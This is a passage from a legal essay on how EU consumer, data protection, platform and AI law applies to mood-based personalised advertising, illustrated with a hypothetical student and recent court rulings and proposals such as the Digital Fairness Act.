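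One reply to Galli is that a single standard gives traders legal certainty. A shop selling across the EU can consider how a reasonably careful person will read its advertisement, but it cannot know every reader's weaknesses. A standard based on those weaknesses might also be paternalistic, since some adults could miss offers they would welcome because other people respond badly to them.

The point about certainty is strong for a shop that shows everyone the same poster, but much weaker for a network that predicts how each person will respond and charges advertisers for the prediction. On paternalism, Galli argues in the thesis that EU law already limits traders' freedom so that consumers can exercise their own. That answers the objection where the law stops a trader from interfering with a decision, but it does not justify banning an advertisement merely because a judge thinks the purchase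 unwise. A court that relied on behavioural evidence would have to distinguish the two cases.

### A stricter test for powerful companies

Laux and colleagues propose a narrower change that would need no new legislation. They would judge behavioural advertising by the average member of the targeted group. If a company selects people because they are likely to make a certain error, a court may assume that the average member of the group will make it. This avoids a dispute about whether consumers in general are rational.

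They would then ask how likely these people are to see an advertisement that tries to exploit the error, and how likely they are to see other relevant advertisements that do not rely on the same profile. If the first is likely and the second is not, their decisions are very probably distorted. Market power affects the second likelihood, because when a few companies control most of the advertising space and data, people may see advertisements based on the same profile wherever they go. The article cites the British competition authority's finding that Google and Facebook together took about 60 per cent of spending on display advertising.

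One of their examples concerns immigrants who cannot yet read the local language. Advertisers exploit their fear of losing their residence status to sell them expensive language certificates that the authorities do not recognise. Because these immigrants get their news online, they see similar advertisements on every site and little information that would correct the advertisers' claims. The student might likewise see advertisements for paid counselling everywhere and never one for a free university service.

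The proposal explains why a dominant company's targeting can do more damage, but it would do little about a small app that exploits the same mood with the same slogan. Galli's objection applies to both. The second question may also be hard to answer, because a court would have to reconstruct advertisements that people did not see. As the article acknowledges, citing Galli's chapter, the Court of Justice's adherence to the rational consumer standard may prevent even this limited change.

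### The 2021 guidance and *Compass Banca*

The European Commission adopted several of these ideas in new guidance on the directive in December 2021. It treats scrolling through a feed, viewing advertising content and clicking on a link as possible transactional decisions, which largely answers Galli's doubt about clicks. It accepts that vulnerability can depend on context and need not come from one of the listed characteristics. It also says that using information about people's vulnerabilities may be undue influence. In one of its examples, which is close to the student's case, a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and uses this to time emotional advertisements.

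For personalised practices, the guidance allows a court to take the perspective of the single person targeted, which is almost exactly what Galli found missing. But the guidance does not bind courts, and the wording of the directive's tests on undue influence and vulnerable groups has not changed. A judge can therefore still find that an advertisement on a screen applies no pressure.

The Court of Justice addressed cognitive biases in *Compass Banca* in November 2024. An Italian bank had offered customers personal loans together with insurance unrelated to the loans. The competition authority considered this an aggressive commercial practice, partly because customers might think they could not get the loan without the insurance. Italy's highest administrative court asked whether the legal concept of the average consumer should now reflect research on the limits of human rationality.

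The judges kept the existing standard but held that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. So a trader can no longer argue that the average consumer is by definition immune to how the trader presents an offer. An authority must still show that the bias is likely, in the circumstances, to materially distort a reasonably careful person's behaviour. The judges also held that offering the loan and the insurance together is not always an aggressive practice.

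In the student's case, the authority could not rely only on research showing that low mood affects judgement. It would need evidence that this slogan, shown at that hour to people with this profile, was likely to sway even a reasonably careful student. In *Compass Banca*, the judges allowed authorities that have found a practice unfair to require a reasonable pause between the two contracts, provided no equally effective measure would restrict the business less. By analogy, an authority that proved its case against the course provider might make it wait until the next day before taking the student's money.

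## Where do the two laws overlap, and what falls between them?

The student first agreed to let the network use their data and later decided to buy the course. The GDPR deals mainly with the first decision and the UCPD with the second. But consumer authorities have also applied the UCPD to people's decisions to hand over their data, and consumer groups and competitors have sued over GDPR breaches.

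### Hiding the commercial use of data

Galli argues in the thesis that people who join a free social network can be taking a transactional decision even though they pay no money, because the company provides the service in return for data that are worth something to it. A company that hides what it does with the data then misleads people about what they are giving up.

The Italian competition authority took this view in its 2018 decision against Facebook. A court later annulled the authority's finding of undue influence, but not its separate finding of misleading conduct. Facebook had told people signing up that the service was free, without making clear that it would make money from their data. The company argued that personal data are not goods for sale and that only data protection law applied. The regional administrative court in Rome rejected that argument in January 2020, and Italy's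 highest administrative court upheld the finding of misleading conduct in 2021.

This approach would help the student only if the network had been secretive. As Galli notes, authorities can review how a company describes its data practices but not the surveillance itself, so a network that openly states that it estimates users' moods does not mislead anyone. An authority would also have to find that clearer information was likely to change people's decision to join, which is hard to show when all their friends are already members. In its guidance on the directive, the Commission considers that a breach of data protection law is not automatically an unfair practice, but that authorities should take it into account when assessing the practice as a whole.

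### What a profile can prove

Data protection law can also provide evidence for a claim of undue influence, which depends partly on whether the network knew about the student's state. The student can request their profile under Article 15 of the GDPR, and the network must keep records of how it uses data and, often, a written risk assessment. If those records show a segment called "low mood, under 25", the network would struggle to deny that it knew whom it was targeting.

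A segment called "4471", which software created by trial and error, is much weaker evidence, so an authority would need the sales figures. In the earlier example, the late-night slogan raised purchases from 400 to 800 per 100,000 accounts that fitted the depressive pattern. Suppose it raised them only from 300 to 310 among other students. The slogan would then work almost entirely on the students who seem depressed, whatever the segment is called. A greater need for counselling could explain part of the difference, so the authority should also test a message that urges students to buy just as strongly without telling them they can't cope.

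To use such evidence, a consumer authority would probably have to consult the data protection authority and avoid contradicting its decisions. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR in its own case under these conditions.

### Consumer groups and competitors in court

The federation of German consumer organisations sued Facebook over free games in its App Center, though no user had asked it to. By clicking "Play now", users let a game's provider collect certain personal data and, in some cases, post on their behalf. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-319/20 that the GDPR allows member states to let consumer associations bring such claims under unfair practices law. The association needs no mandate and does not have to show that the company infringed a particular person's rights, provided the data use is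 liable to affect the rights of identifiable people.

When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Court of Justice found in March 2025 that Facebook had withheld material information from consumers. It reasoned that people need to know the extent and purpose of the data use before they decide to join a service that makes money from their data.

In October 2024, in case C-21/23, the Court of Justice held that national law may also let competitors sue over GDPR breaches as unfair practices. A German pharmacist had sued a rival who sold medicines on Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their health data. The court also treated the order details as health data, although the medicines needed no prescription and the buyer might have ordered them for someone else. That strengthens the argument that a guess about the student's depression is health data too.

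A rival counselling service could therefore sue the provider that profited from the student's profile, if national law allows it. Both rulings permit member states to allow such suits but do not require them to. The rival would also have to find out that the profile existed.

### Two students and a study planner

Suppose the student uses a study-planning app instead of a social network, so the Digital Services Act does not apply. The student freely and explicitly agrees to mood-based advertising, and the app advertises the counselling course at one in the morning with the same late-night slogan.

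A data protection authority could object only on grounds of fairness, and a consumer authority would see an accurate price and a slogan that most people would ignore. Each authority might therefore approve the part of the practice it knows best, even though the harm comes from combining the slogan with the mood estimate. The slogan would do little damage on a poster, and the app could harmlessly use the mood estimate to suggest a break.

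Now suppose the app built a profile of another student without asking permission, then showed the student a plain advertisement: "Online counselling, ten sessions, €60". Building the profile breached the GDPR, so the authority can fine the company and order it to delete the data. The student can claim compensation for any actual damage, even if it is minor. Distress at discovering the profile might qualify. The UCPD offers little here, since a truthful, plain advertisement does not impair anyone's ability to decide. It would help only if the app had misled the student about its use of data.

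The plain advertisement may still threaten autonomy in one of the ways Galli identifies, by restricting the options the student sees. The student saw a paid course but not the university's free counselling service. The GDPR has no rule on the range of offers a person should see, and the UCPD generally requires traders to inform consumers about their own products, not about alternatives. If the student validly consented to the profile, this restriction would probably be lawful under both.

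### Advertisements that nobody else sees

Someone must also notice a breach before either law can help. In his 2020 article, Galli points out that control of traditional marketing relied on advertisements being public. An official can see a misleading billboard or television commercial, but only the target sees a personalised message. The target may not recognise it as manipulation, since manipulation works partly by escaping notice. Companies also keep their algorithms secret, few consumers understand the technology, and some machine-learning systems are opaque even to specialists.

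A consumer who does notice may sensibly do nothing, because complaining is more trouble than the loss is worth. If the course costs €60, no student loses more than that, but the 400 extra purchases per 100,000 accounts bring in €24,000, or €1.2 million across five million similar accounts.

To partly address the problem of small losses, EU law has since June 2023 required member states to let qualified organisations seek injunctions and compensation on behalf of groups of consumers for breaches of both the GDPR and the UCPD. But an organisation cannot sue over an advertisement it does not know about, so Galli wants some form of public monitoring. He points to the disclosure duty in the American DETOUR bill, which would let competitors as well as authorities check what companies are testing.

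### Reading the laws together

In *Manipulation by Algorithms* (2021), the German legal scholar Philipp Hacker argues that unfair practices, data protection and privacy law should be read together. For the student who agreed to mood estimates, this could mean that the sensitivity of the data counts towards the unfairness of the slogan, and that the exploitative slogan counts against the lawfulness of the data use, so neither authority could approve its part of the practice without considering the other.

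Such a reading can start without new legislation, which is a considerable advantage. But it depends on courts and authorities in 27 countries being willing to adopt it, and companies would find it hard to predict when two steps that look lawful add up to an unlawful practice.

Zardiashvili's 2024 thesis centres on power and dignity. Treating a person merely as a means violates their dignity, in the sense familiar from Kant. This is a reason to object to the late-night advertisement even if the counselling helps the student, because the company used their low mood to influence them. The imbalance of power also explains why the student's agreement does not settle the matter, since the company designed the choice and knows far more about its consequences.

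An appeal to dignity captures what is disturbing about the case better than a calculation of financial loss does. It is harder to turn into a rule, because every advertiser uses people's attention to make money, and an authority would need to decide when that becomes an affront to dignity. Hacker's approach gives the authority more guidance in an ordinary case. Dignity is most useful for justifying outright bans, where legislators do not want the outcome to depend on consent or proof of loss.

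### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act contains two such bans. Article 26(3) prohibits advertising based on profiling with sensitive data, and Article 28(2) prohibits advertising based on profiling to users whom the platform knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's decision was distorted. But the bans do not apply to small companies or to services that are not online platforms, such as the study planner. They also do not protect an adult whose profile reveals only tiredness or loneliness.

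Article 26 also requires platforms to label advertisements, name who paid for them and give users direct access to the main criteria for choosing the audience. The student could then find out why the course appeared without making a GDPR request, though a vague entry such as "interested in wellbeing" would explain little. Under Article 39, the largest platforms must keep a public archive of their advertisements. Rivals and researchers can search it, which allows some of the monitoring Galli wanted, but it does not show which advertisements an individual student saw at a particular time.

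Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, but it excludes practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), legislators left this gap deliberately.

The size of the gap depends on what "covered" means. If it means everything the UCPD applies to, Article 25 hardly ever reaches advertising, even when the UCPD permits the practice. Its reach would also shrink whenever courts or the Commission broadened what counts as a transactional decision. If "covered" means only what the other laws prohibit, Article 25 can prohibit practices they allow. The Commission has already enforced the article. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its blue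 tick misled users about which accounts it had verified and partly because of defects in its advertising archive.

### The AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Much of the wording comes from the UCPD, including the idea of a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

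The article partly addresses Galli's worry about feedback loops, because a distorting effect can be enough even if nobody intended harm. But the system must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Selling someone a real €60 course would rarely meet that threshold. An authority could argue that small losses add up to significant harm for a group, which the text allows for, but under the preamble, common and legitimate advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The ban is better suited to an app that drives a depressed student into serious debt.

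### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with a regulation, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would keep the directive's main rules, add new ones for digital markets, and apply directly in every member state. The Parliament and the Council must still agree on the proposal before it can become law.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome two clarifications in the Act's text. Continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, and personal circumstances would count as a possible source of vulnerability. The rule on vulnerable groups would refer to disability instead of infirmity and add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A depressed student would fit this wording much better than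 the present one, but a lonely or tired student might not fit it, because the circumstance must be grave.

Article 10 would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface, without the exclusion in the Digital Services Act. It might not cover the late-night slogan, because the slogan is a message rather than part of the interface. Article 12 would extend the bans on profiling minors and using sensitive data beyond online platforms, so the study planner could no longer choose advertisements based on inferred depression.

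The Commission left out a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, although the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in its impact assessment had included one. Article 13 would restrict harmful personalised pricing when a trader knows that the consumer is vulnerable. The planner might therefore break the law by charging a lonely student more for the course, but whether it could advertise the course to them at the hour when they felt loneliest would still depend on the general tests inherited from the UCPD. The journalist Dachwitz (2026), in *Eine verpasste Chance*, complains that consumers also remain unprotected against tracking and the trade in their data.

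The advertising and technology industries want authorities to enforce existing rules first. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (Peters, 2026) presents the case of CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, which warns of duplicate obligations and several authorities overseeing the same practice. The argument has some merit, since the student's advertisement on a social network is already unlawful and a second ban would not lead anyone to discover it. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"*, published in October 2026, concludes that the Digital Services Act has not yet made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. But it also identifies gaps in the law, and better enforcement would not extend the existing ban to the study planner.

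The industry also objects on privacy grounds. Rut Morawetz of the Austrian online advertising association, quoted in medianet's *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act* (2026), says that a duty to detect users' emotional states in real time would force companies to collect the data the GDPR protects. This is a weak argument for a company that already estimates moods in order to sell, because it can comply by stopping. Articles 12 and 13 also state that traders need not process extra data to identify minors or vulnerable people. The objection is stronger for segment 4471, because a company that wants to know whether its software has learned to exploit depression may have to find out which users are depressed. It could reduce the problem by testing with volunteers, or by not letting software vary emotional messages from person to person.

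### Protecting users without making them passive

Galli (2025), in *Individual Autonomy in AdTech*, distinguishes four ways in which EU law protects autonomy in advertising technology: consent to data processing; transparency and control over how companies match profiles with advertisements; risk management and accountability; and restrictions on exploiting users' information and the interface. He finds that their effectiveness varies, and warns that relying on platforms and regulators to protect autonomy may leave users passive and without genuine agency.

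In the student's case, for example, a network might manage the risk by deciding not to show counselling advertisements to students who seem depressed. It would still monitor their moods, though now to protect them, and they would not know that it had classified them or be able to ask for the offers back. Galli's warning is consistent with his earlier doubts about consent, because people can lack real control both when a company asks them to agree to everything and when it decides everything for them.

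Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at EDRi, makes almost the opposite criticism of the Digital Fairness Act in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She argues that it still leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. For features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, the proposal largely requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered making companies turn such features off by default, but rejected this partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent preferred that consumers opt in.

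The same choice of default would largely meet both concerns about advertising. If companies had to leave mood-based advertising off until someone asked for it, a tired student would not have to find a setting at one in the morning, and a student who wanted offers of counselling could turn it on. Companies would have an incentive to keep asking, as they do with cookies, but the proposal would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, so the app could not ask again every night.
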